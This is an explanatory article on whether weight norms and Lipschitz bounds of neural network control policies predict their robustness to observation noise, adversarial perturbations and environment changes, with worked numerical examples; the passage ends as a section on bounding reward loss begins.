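# Weight norms as complexity measures of neural network policies, and whether they track robustness

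## Policies, perturbations and measures of complexity

A neural network policy is a function that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. For example, a walking robot's controller may be a policy that maps joint angles and velocities to motor torques. Sensors are never exact, and a policy that performs well on accurate readings can fail on slightly wrong ones. Testing for such failures takes many runs under many kinds of disturbance. Can we instead predict from a policy's weights how badly it will perform when its observations are disturbed?

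Researchers have proposed several measures of a policy network's complexity, and the best known are based on the size of its weights. A network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so an error in the observation grows or shrinks as it passes through, and larger weights allow it to grow more. Whether the resulting error in the action harms performance depends on the task, and the weights alone give no information about the task.

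### A policy as a small network

The policies in this literature are mostly small feed-forward networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Between layers the network applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation, to every number separately. With two hidden layers the whole policy is

$$\mu(x) = W_3\,\sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3,$$

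where $x$ is the observation, the $W_i$ are the weight matrices, the $b_i$ are the biases and $\sigma$ is the activation. Two common activations are the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, used two hidden layers of 64 tanh units for seven simulated robotics tasks. For an observation of three numbers and a single action, a network of that shape has 4,481 parameters.

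Reinforcement learning sets these parameters by trial and error. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward (or charges a cost) at each step, and the training algorithm changes the weights so as to raise the expected total. Policy gradient methods do this by following an estimate of the form

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better that action was than the policy's average in the same state. A step along $\hat g$ makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, reuses each batch of experience for several such steps and removes the incentive to move an action's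 probability too far from its old value in one round. Its objective can also include a bonus for keeping the actions random, weighted by the entropy coefficient.

Because the gradient involves probabilities, the policy has to be random during training. For continuous actions the usual choice is a Gaussian policy, in which the network's output is only the mean:

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\, \mathrm{diag}(v)\big).$$

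The variances $v$ are separate trainable numbers that do not depend on the observation. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) uses this form, with a mean network of depth 2 and width 64, partly because it simplifies the analysis. An error in the observation then shifts only the mean of the action distribution, so a study of sensitivity can consider the weights of the mean network alone. When the actions are discrete, as in a video game, the network produces a score for each action and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

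### Four things that "robustness" means

Authors use "robust" for at least four properties of a policy, and evidence about one may not apply to the others. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with over sixty tasks, classifies disturbances by where they enter (the observation, the action or the environment) and by whether they are random, adversarial or a shift in the conditions themselves. It criticizes existing work, which tends to address a single type of disturbance and evaluate it in one-off environments.

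**Random observation noise** is the simplest case. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues model it by adding independent Gaussian errors, with standard deviation $\sigma_Y$, to every reading. The system itself continues to follow its true dynamics; only the policy's input is wrong. Let $J^{\pi}$ be the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$ without noise and $J^{\pi,\epsilon}$ its expected cost with noise. The excess risk under noise, and its rate, are

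$$\mathcal{R}^{\pi} = J^{\pi,\epsilon} - J^{\pi}, \qquad \mathring{\mathcal{R}}^{\pi} = \frac{J^{\pi,\epsilon} - J^{\pi}}{J^{\pi}}.$$

A policy with a risk of 100 without noise and 130 with it has an excess risk of 30 and a rate of 0.3. Dividing by the risk without noise makes different tasks comparable, but it can make a poor policy look better. A policy whose risk rises from 200 to 240 has a lower rate, 0.2, although its excess risk is larger, at 40, and it is the worse policy with or without noise.

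**Adversarial observation perturbations** are worst-case errors rather than random ones. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this as the state-adversarial setting. Each true state $s$ has a set $B(s)$ of permitted false observations, for instance all readings within the error range of a sensor. An adversary picks one of them, $\nu(s)$, and the policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, while the environment moves on from the true state $s$. The paper gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are off by a few metres, the car's true position is unchanged, but the planned route may lead into a wall.

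Finding the attack that does the most damage over a whole run is hard when the attacker cannot differentiate through the system's dynamics. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) explains that attackers then commonly solve an easier problem, which is to find the small perturbation at each step that changes the action most. This attack does not account for reward, so it may use its whole budget on a large change of action that does no harm.

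Zhang and colleagues also construct a small environment with three states, in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary earns nothing once an adversary can swap the states the policy observes. A policy that acts at random in every state is not optimal, but the same adversary cannot affect it, and it still earns something. Insensitivity alone is easy to achieve. A network with all its weights at zero has the lowest possible weight norm, and false observations cannot change its output, but it is useless for most tasks. Robustness scores should therefore be reported alongside performance without an adversary.

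With **changed dynamics**, the observations are correct but the environment differs from training. For example, a robot's leg may be longer, or the floor may have less friction. Much theoretical work under the name of robust reinforcement learning concerns this case, and assumes that the environment may have the worst transition probabilities from some set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing it with robustness to perturbed observations. Delays fall between the two. Barbara and colleagues tested pendulum swing-up policies with a delay of two samples, or 0.1 seconds. Each reading was correct when the sensor took it but out of date when the policy used it, so the error was the distance the pendulum had moved in the meantime, which depends on its speed rather than on a fixed noise level.

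**Performance on unseen environments** need not involve any faulty reading at all. The policy trains on some environments and then faces new ones, and the usual measure is the generalisation gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{train}) - R(\pi, \text{test}),$$

the expected reward on the training environments minus that on the test environments. (In supervised learning, where the score is a loss, the order is reversed.) In Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full distribution. A policy that averages 20 points on the first and 14 on the second has a gap of 6. A policy that plays at random has a gap of about zero, which is why the survey recommends the gap as an addition to test performance and not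 as a replacement for it.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports that policies trained on levels of the game *Sonic the Hedgehog* depended heavily on the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen, which happened to correlate with progress. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised one network's average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141. This fault differs from sensor noise because the policy relied on the wrong pixels even though every pixel was accurate. A measure of sensitivity to small errors may not detect it.

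### Complexity measures and matrix norms

A complexity measure assigns a non-negative number to a trained model and is meant to predict how the model behaves beyond its training conditions. The definition comes from the theory of generalisation in supervised learning, where Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how well several such measures explain why large networks do well on new data. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues extended the norm-based measures to policies and observation noise. They claim heuristic support for this extension, but no proof. Even in supervised learning, such measures have limited explanatory power, according to the evidence reviewed in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026).

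The number of parameters is a complexity measure by this definition, but unlike norms, it cannot distinguish between policies of the same shape, since all networks with 4,481 parameters get the same score. The scale of a norm has no meaning on its own because, as Neyshabur and colleagues point out, any increasing transformation of a measure is an equivalent measure, and comparisons make sense only within a given class of models, such as one architecture.

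A norm of a matrix is a single number for its size. The operator norm for a given $p$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, when the $p$-norm measures the vector's length before and after. For $p=1$ that length is the sum of the absolute entries, for $p=2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean length, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest absolute entry. The Frobenius norm is not an operator norm. It treats the matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the Euclidean length of the list. Take the matrix

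$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Norm | How to compute it | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | largest column sum of absolute entries | 2 |
| p = 2 (spectral norm) | largest singular value | 1.414 |
| p = ∞ | largest row sum of absolute entries | 2 |
| Frobenius | square root of the sum of squared entries | 2 |

The vector (1, 1) shows why the values differ. The matrix sends it to (2, 0). Its largest entry doubles, from 1 to 2, but its Euclidean length grows only from 1.414 to 2, a factor of 1.414. This matrix stretches every vector's Euclidean length by that factor, while the Frobenius norm is higher because it combines the stretching in both directions. The Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. The notation can be confusing because Neyshabur and colleagues use the subscripts 1 and ∞ for norms over the individual entries, which for $A$ would be 4 and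 1.

From these norms Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues build the two measures that matter most for policies. The norm product multiplies the norms of the layers, and the total parameter norm puts all the parameters of the mean network into one vector $\theta_\mu$ and takes its length:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{l} \lVert W_i \rVert_p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert \theta_\mu \rVert_p .$$

Both the product and the total norm are computed for $p = 1, 2, \infty$, and the product is also computed for the Frobenius norm.

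Rescaling a network's weights can change its total parameter norm without changing its norm product or the function it computes. Consider a network whose first layer is $A$ and whose second layer is the single row (1, 1), with a ReLU between them and no biases. For $p=2$, the norm product is 1.414 × 1.414 = 2, and the total parameter norm is √6, about 2.45. Doubling every weight in the first layer and halving every weight in the second leaves the function unchanged, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. The norm product is still 2, but the total parameter norm rises to about 4.06. The same rescaling would change the function of a network with tanh units, because tanh does not scale in proportion to its input. The total norm also includes the biases, which shift a network's output without making it more sensitive to its input.

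### The Lipschitz constant

What the norm product is trying to capture is the network's greatest sensitivity, and the exact name for that is the Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \le L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2.$$

In one dimension, the Lipschitz constant $L$ is the steepest slope of the graph, ignoring sign. Suppose a policy sets a torque of tanh(5x), where x is the observed angle of a pendulum in radians. The slope is steepest at zero, where it equals 5, so $L = 5$, and an error of 0.1 in the angle can change the torque by at most 0.5. Near zero, the change comes close to that limit. At an angle of 1, the curve is almost flat, and the same error changes the torque by less than 0.001. The constant depends on the steepest point in the whole input space, even if the pendulum never reaches it.

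The Lipschitz constant also depends on how one measures the changes in input and output. Euclidean length is the common choice, and the corresponding norm for weight matrices is the spectral norm. Measuring a change by its largest entry suits a sensor array in which each reading has its own error limit. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) accordingly uses the product of the layers' ∞-norms for policies that learn by imitation.

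Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, as Barbara and colleagues note, so no efficient general method is known. The norm product takes a few lines of code and, for networks with the usual activations, gives an upper bound on the constant, though not always a tight one. In the toy network above, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant and the norm product for $p=2$ are both 2. With the largest entry as the measure of size, the constant is again 2, but the norm product for $p=\infty$ is 4.

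## How layer norms bound a policy's sensitivity

The product of the layer norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant because an error passes through the layers in turn, and each layer can magnify it by at most that layer's norm. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace this bound to work by Szegedy and colleagues on image classifiers. The bound applies unchanged to the mean network of a policy.

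### The proof

Suppose the policy receives the observation $x'$ when the true one is $x$. The first layer computes $W_1x + b_1$ in one case and $W_1x' + b_1$ in the other. The bias cancels in the difference, which is $W_1(x - x')$, and by the definition of the operator norm

$$\lVert W_1(x-x')\rVert_p \le \lVert W_1\rVert_p\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_p .$$

The layer then applies the activation $\sigma$ to each unit separately. ReLU and tanh both have slopes between 0 and 1, so $|\sigma(a)-\sigma(a')| \le |a-a'|$ for any two numbers $a$ and $a'$. No entry of the difference can grow in magnitude, so no $p$-norm of the difference can grow either.

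The remaining layers repeat these two steps. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the inputs to the two activation layers, and $h_1'$ and $h_2'$ for the same quantities under the false observation. For a policy with two hidden layers,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\lVert \mu(x)-\mu(x')\rVert_p
&\le \lVert W_3\rVert_p\,\lVert \sigma(h_2)-\sigma(h_2')\rVert_p
\le \lVert W_3\rVert_p\,\lVert h_2-h_2'\rVert_p\\
&\le \lVert W_3\rVert_p\,\lVert W_2\rVert_p\,\lVert h_1-h_1'\rVert_p
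\le \lVert W_3\rVert_p\,\lVert W_2\rVert_p\,\lVert W_1\rVert_p\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_p .
\end{aligned}
$$

This holds for every pair of observations, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the norms. If the three spectral norms are 3, 2 and 0.5, their product is 3, and an observation error of length 0.1 moves the mean action by at most 0.3. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) states the result for any number of layers, for both fully connected and convolutional networks, and for any $p$.

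The proof requires activations that never increase the difference between two inputs, and some activations always shrink it. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correct the Lipschitz constants of the sigmoid and the softmax, which earlier papers gave as 1, to 1/4 and 1/2. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but for a policy with two hidden layers of sigmoid units the plain norm product is at least 16 times too high. For a policy over discrete actions, the softmax constant of 1/2 means that the vector of action probabilities moves at most half as far as the vector of scores, in Euclidean length. An activation whose slope exceeds 1 needs either an extra factor in the product or a correction in the network itself. GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, reaches a slope of 1.1289, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with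 Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, divide GeLU by that number.

### What each norm controls

The choice of $p$ determines how the bound measures error in the observation and change in the action. With $p=2$, both are Euclidean lengths. With $p=\infty$, the bound limits the largest absolute change in any component of the action, given the largest absolute error in any component of the observation. With $p=1$, it limits the sum of the absolute changes, given the sum of the absolute errors.

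If each of a robot's 16 sensors may be off by up to 0.1, the largest error is at most 0.1, but the Euclidean length of the error vector can reach 0.4. Suppose the norm product is 5 for $p=2$ and 8 for $p=\infty$. The Euclidean bound then allows a component of the action to move by 5 × 0.4 = 2, while the $p=\infty$ bound allows only 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, even though its norm product is larger.

Converting between norms introduces a factor that depends on the number of inputs or outputs. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* bounds the Euclidean change in the action by multiplying the product of ∞-norms by the number of outputs $m$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{m}$ would be enough, which for 16 outputs is a factor of 4 instead of 16.

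The product of the Frobenius norms is also a valid bound for Euclidean distances, since the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. The spectral norm is the matrix's largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. The two are equal only if the matrix has at most one nonzero singular value. For a 64 × 64 matrix that stretches all directions equally, the Frobenius norm is 8 times the spectral norm.

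For random matrices, the gap between the Frobenius and spectral norms grows with width. A 64 × 64 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/64, a common scale for initial weights, has a spectral norm of about 2 and a Frobenius norm of about 8. At width 256, with variance 1/256, the spectral norm is still about 2, but the Frobenius norm is about 16. For three of the 64-wide matrices, the product of the spectral norms is about 8 and the product of the Frobenius norms is about 512. A policy with a Frobenius product of 500 is therefore not necessarily more sensitive than one with a spectral product of 10, and comparisons of Frobenius products across widths partly reflect the difference in width.

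Newhouse and colleagues adjust for width by multiplying a layer's spectral norm by $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}/d_{\text{out}}}$, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are its numbers of inputs and outputs. This makes individual layers of different shapes comparable. The hidden widths cancel in the product over a whole feed-forward network, so the rescaled product ranks policies with the same observations and actions in the same order as the plain spectral product.

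### From the total parameter norm to the product

An inequality connects the total parameter norm to the norm product. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never above their arithmetic mean. Applied to the squared Frobenius norms of $l$ layers, this gives

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{l}\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2\Big)^{1/l} \le \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2 \le \frac{\lVert\theta_\mu\rVert_2^2}{l},$$

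and therefore

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\mu)\;\le\;\prod_{i=1}^{l}\lVert W_i\rVert_2\;\le\;\prod_{i=1}^{l}\lVert W_i\rVert_F\;\le\;\Big(\frac{\lVert\theta_\mu\rVert_2^2}{l}\Big)^{l/2}.$$

The biases are part of $\theta_\mu$, so they can only loosen the last step. A three-layer policy with a total norm of 12 has a Lipschitz constant of at most $48^{1.5}$, about 333. Halving the total norm to 6 lowers this bound eightfold, to about 42. This bound is the formal reason to expect that shrinking all the weights makes a policy smoother.

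A small total norm guarantees low sensitivity, but a large one does not imply high sensitivity. For example, the toy network of the previous section, with the matrix $A$ followed by the row (1, 1), has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and its total norm gives an upper limit of 3 on that constant. Doubling the first layer and halving the second raises the limit to 8.25 without changing the function.

The total norm for $p=\infty$ is the largest absolute parameter, and it gives a much weaker bound. If no weight exceeds $w$ in absolute value in a policy with three inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, the absolute values in each row of the three weight matrices sum to at most $3w$, $64w$ and $64w$, respectively. The product of the matrices' ∞-norms is therefore at most 12,288$w^3$.

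### One function, two norm products

Rescaling whole layers of a ReLU network changes the total norm but not the norm product. Rescaling single neurons can change both. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units, one output, no biases and the weights

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first unit computes $\mathrm{relu}(10x_1)$ and the output layer multiplies it by 0.1, which gives $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$. The second computes $\mathrm{relu}(0.1x_2)$, and multiplying by 10 gives $\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$. The network's function is

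$$f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2).$$

Where both inputs are positive, the gradient is (1, 1). Its length there is 1.414, the maximum over all inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.414. But each matrix has a spectral norm of about 10, so the product of the norms is about 100.

We can divide the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, then do the reverse for the second unit. This gives $W_1=I$ and $W_2=(1,\,1)$, with the same output for every input.

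| Measure | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean Lipschitz constant | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Norm product, p = 2 | 100 | 1.414 |
| Norm product, p = ∞ | 101 | 2 |
| Norm product, p = 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Frobenius product | 100 | 2 |
| Total parameter norm, p = 2 | 14.14 | 2 |
| Path norm | 2 | 2 |

Replacing 10 and 0.1 with 1,000 and 0.001 would also leave the function unchanged, but the product would be a million. A high norm product in a ReLU policy may therefore come from how awkwardly the weights are divided between layers rather than from the policy's behaviour.

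The path norm, in the last row, does not change under the rescaling. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to an output. The path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path and adds the results. Here two paths have non-zero weights, and the sum is 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 before rescaling and 1 + 1 = 2 after it. Rescaling multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor, so the product along each path stays the same. In a large network, one can compute the path norm without listing the paths by replacing every weight with its absolute value, dropping the biases and activations, feeding in a vector of ones, and adding the outputs.

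For a policy with one output, the path norm is also an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant when observation error is measured by its largest entry. Each unit's change is at most the sum of its incoming changes times the absolute weights, and applying this bound layer by layer gives the path norm. The path norm is at most the norm product for $p=\infty$, because the ∞-norm of a product of matrices is no larger than the product of their ∞-norms. In the example it equals the exact constant, but it can be larger for other networks because taking absolute values removes any cancellation between positive and negative weights. For the network with matrix $A$, the path norm is 4, twice the true value.

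*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to networks such as ResNets and U-nets. Its bound limits how far the output moves when the parameters change. It does not directly limit the effect of a change in the input, such as a bad sensor reading.

Many small control policies use tanh units, whose output does not scale in proportion to their input. With these units, the two sets of weights in the example give different policies. At $x=1$, $0.1\tanh(10x)$ is about 0.1 but $\tanh(x)$ is 0.76. The rescaling approximately preserves the policy only when the inputs to the units stay close to zero, where tanh is nearly a straight line. The norm product still overestimates the Lipschitz constant for the original weights. Both terms have slope 1 at zero, so the constant is again 1.414,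 while the product is again 100.

### Why the product overestimates

The exact constant depends on how the layers act together. By the chain rule, a small error at the observation $x$ passes through the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives:

$$D\mu(x)=W_3\,J_2(x)\,W_2\,J_1(x)\,W_1 .$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are diagonal matrices of the activation slopes at $x$. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this product over all observations. The norm product replaces that maximum with a product of separate maxima.

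**The layers stretch different directions.** The norm product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most, its first singular vector, comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. These directions don't align in the example above, where the first layer multiplies $x_1$ by 10 and the second multiplies it by 0.1. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that in an idealised wide network, where one singular value dominates each layer and the singular vectors are random, the network's sensitivity falls below the norm product by a factor of $\pi$ for each activation layer. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the norm product would be about 100 times too high.

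They also measured the gap in trained networks of different depths, each with two inputs and 20 ReLU units per layer. With only two inputs, a grid search can find the steepest point almost exactly. Their method, SeqLip, bounds neighbouring layers in pairs instead of one at a time.

| Layers | Frobenius product | Spectral product | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
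| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The spectral product is about 5 times the steepest slope at four layers and over 1,100 times at ten. Because this overestimate grows with depth, it distorts comparisons between policies of different depths and can even reverse their order. From five layers to seven, the spectral product more than doubles while the steepest slope falls slightly.

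Policies with similar spectral products can also differ in sensitivity. Barbara and colleagues trained Pong policies from three types of layer whose spectral norms are all approximately 1, and scaled each network to a chosen overall bound. With that bound at 100, the largest ratio of output change to input change found by a search averaged 17.4, 42.4 and 47.0 for the three types. Policies of all three types won on average. The search may have missed the steepest point, so the true gap could be smaller. In principle, alignment explains part of the variation. Every singular value of an orthogonal layer is 1, so the layer preserves the length of a change in any direction, and misalignment between neighbouring orthogonal layers does not shrink it.

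**Units are inactive or saturated.** The slopes in $J_1$ and $J_2$ are often below 1. A ReLU with a negative input has slope 0, and a tanh unit with an input of 3 has a slope of about 0.01. The biases help determine which units are active for a given input, but the norm product does not include them. In some networks, certain units can never be active together. For example, the network $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ computes $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weights are the column (1, −1) followed by the row (1, −1), and their norm product is 2, a slope the network could reach only if both units were active at once.

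The bound covers all possible inputs, including observations that never occur. Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network had a slope of at most 10.0 at the points in its dataset, but 17.1 elsewhere in the input space. The relevant measure for a policy in use is a local Lipschitz constant, which covers the observations the policy meets and the errors around them. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* notes for this reason that a policy with a large global constant need not be fragile.

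The bound is also uninformative when it exceeds the largest possible change in the action. Barbara and colleagues' pendulum accepts torques between −1 and 1, so no observation error can change the applied torque by more than 2. With a norm product of 100, the bound for an observation error of 0.1 is 10, five times that maximum.

Despite these faults, a very large difference in the norm product can accompany a real difference in robustness. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on clean images but had bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly under adversarial attack. But this was a single pair, and the networks also differed in optimizer and in how training restrained their weights.

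### Tighter estimates

Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They show that a fast method for computing it could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is known to be hard. The difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of active units. A policy with 128 hidden ReLU units has $2^{128}$ conceivable combinations, about $3\times10^{38}$, though many of them never occur. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so good estimates may still be possible for a small policy. Scaman and Virmaux consider a grid search practical up to about five inputs, which covers a pendulum policy with three.

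For more inputs, a better upper bound comes from semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices that computers can solve in polynomial time. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method, LipSDP. It starts from a fact about each hidden unit. If the unit's input changes by $d_i$ and its output by $e_i$, then a slope between 0 and 1 implies

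$$e_i(d_i-e_i)\ge 0 .$$

For a network with one hidden layer and an observation error $\delta$, we have $d=W_1\delta$, and the output changes by $W_2e$. LipSDP looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which some non-negative multipliers $\lambda_i$ satisfy

$$\lVert W_2e\rVert_2^2+2\sum_i\lambda_i\,e_i(d_i-e_i)\;\le\;\rho\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{for all }\delta\text{ and }e .$$

The sum is never negative for changes that can really happen, so the inequality guarantees $\lVert W_2e\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\rho}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz upper bound.

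In the rescaling example, the multipliers 0.02 and 200 give $\rho=2$ and a bound of 1.414, which is the exact constant. LipSDP-Neuron can undo the uneven scaling because it has a separate multiplier for each neuron. LipSDP-Layer, a variant that needs less compute, has one multiplier for the whole layer, so its best bound for the original weights is about 50. Even LipSDP-Neuron can be loose. It returns 2 for $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, whose exact constant is 1, because it allows both units to be active at once.

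Fazlyab and colleagues describe a third variant, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate, but it relies on a constraint that ReLU units can violate. The constraint is that if the inputs to any two units change by the same amount, their outputs must also change by the same amount. But if both inputs rise by 1 while one unit stays active and the other stays inactive, the first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. A bound derived from this constraint is therefore not guaranteed to hold.

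The paper's claim that its bounds nearly equal the true Lipschitz constants of handwritten-digit classifiers also calls for some caution. The comparison uses the spectral norm of the multiplied weight matrices, $\lVert W_l\cdots W_1\rVert_2$, as a lower bound on the constant, but in ReLU networks this norm can exceed the constant. For example, the norm for $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ is 2, while the constant is 1. The LipSDP-Neuron bounds are still valid upper bounds, and in the experiments they were tighter than those of the two rival methods.

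These tighter bounds take longer to compute. On a nine-core machine, LipSDP-Neuron needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. A larger network can be split into blocks and the bounds for the blocks multiplied together, but the result is looser because of each split. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) instead breaks the large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this family as still much less scalable than the norm product. This is a serious obstacle for large image models but hardly matters for a control policy with two layers of 64 units, so a study of such policies need not rely on the norm product alone.

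From below, a search over observations and perturbations gives an empirical Lipschitz lower bound. Barbara and colleagues use gradient ascent on the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert\mu(x+v)-\mu(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert v\rVert_2}$$

over observations $x$ in a bounded region and small perturbations $v$. Whatever ratio the search finds is a real instance of sensitivity, but a weak search makes a network look smoother than it is. On Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, simulated annealing, a randomised search, reached only 5.8 where the grid search found 17.1. Used together, an upper and a lower bound enclose the true constant. If the interval for one policy lies entirely above the interval for another, the order of their constants is certain.

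### Normalisation and attention

Many training programs standardise observations before passing them to the policy network, by subtracting a running mean $m$ and dividing each reading by its running standard deviation, an entry of the vector $s$. The policy as a function of the raw observation then has $W_1\,\mathrm{diag}(1/s)$ as its effective first layer. If a reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, a sensor error of 0.05 enters the network as 0.5. Two policies with identical weights but different values of $s$ therefore have the same norm product but can differ greatly in their sensitivity to the same sensor error. If $m$ and $s$ stay fixed after training, one can account for this by computing the product with the effective first layer or by measuring the noise in standardised units.

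Layer normalisation causes more trouble because its scale depends on the current input. It takes the vector $h$ of values in a layer and computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)=\frac{h-\mathrm{mean}(h)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(h)+\varepsilon}},$$

usually followed by trainable factors and offsets. Doubling the weights and biases of the layer before it doubles both the numerator and, apart from the small constant $\varepsilon$, the denominator. The function hardly changes, although the norm product has doubled. At the same time, the division can magnify errors greatly when the entries of $h$ are nearly equal. The largest possible factor is $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or 316 for $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. With $\varepsilon=0$ there is no finite Lipschitz constant at all. A product of weight norms that leaves out this factor is no longer an upper bound, and one that includes it at every layer is too large to be of much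 use.

The argument fails more thoroughly for dot-product self-attention, the central operation of a transformer. Self-attention takes a sequence of vectors and replaces each with a weighted average over the sequence, with weights from a softmax of dot products between the vectors. Kim and colleagues prove that it has no finite Lipschitz constant under any $p$-norm, except when its parameters make it trivial. In their proof, one element of the sequence is zero, so its output is the plain average of all the elements. Moving that element slightly away from zero shifts the average towards some elements and away from others, and the output changes more when the elements are further apart.

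With one-dimensional elements 0, $t$ and $-t$, and weights that make the dot-product factor equal to 1, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first element is

$$\frac{2t^2}{3}+\frac13 .$$

This is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and about 6,667 for $t=100$. The weights are the same in all three cases.

A bound becomes possible if the inputs stay within a known range, which *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) regards as a mild restriction because real inputs are finite. But the bound then depends on the range as well as the weights, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) adds that it grows with sequence length. Kim and colleagues propose a different attention operation that uses distances between elements instead of dot products and ties some of the weights together. This operation has a finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs,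 though their Euclidean bound on that constant still rises with sequence length.

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether a transformer can work well when its sensitivity is bounded throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, changed the attention scaling, replaced each residual connection (which adds a block's input to its output) with a weighted average, and limited the norm of every weight matrix. A small model trained on Shakespeare's text predicted 60% of the next tokens correctly with a bound below 2. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21%, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to relax the weight limits until the bound was $10^{264}$. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, while the baseline's was 148,480.

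## From bounded sensitivity to bounded loss of reward

A Lipschitz bound limits how far one false observation can move one action, but the reward also depends on what happens afterwards. A walking robot that misplaces its foot starts the next step from a different state, from which it may recover or fall. To bound the loss of reward using the weights, we also need to know how much a small change in an action can reduce the reward over the rest of the run.

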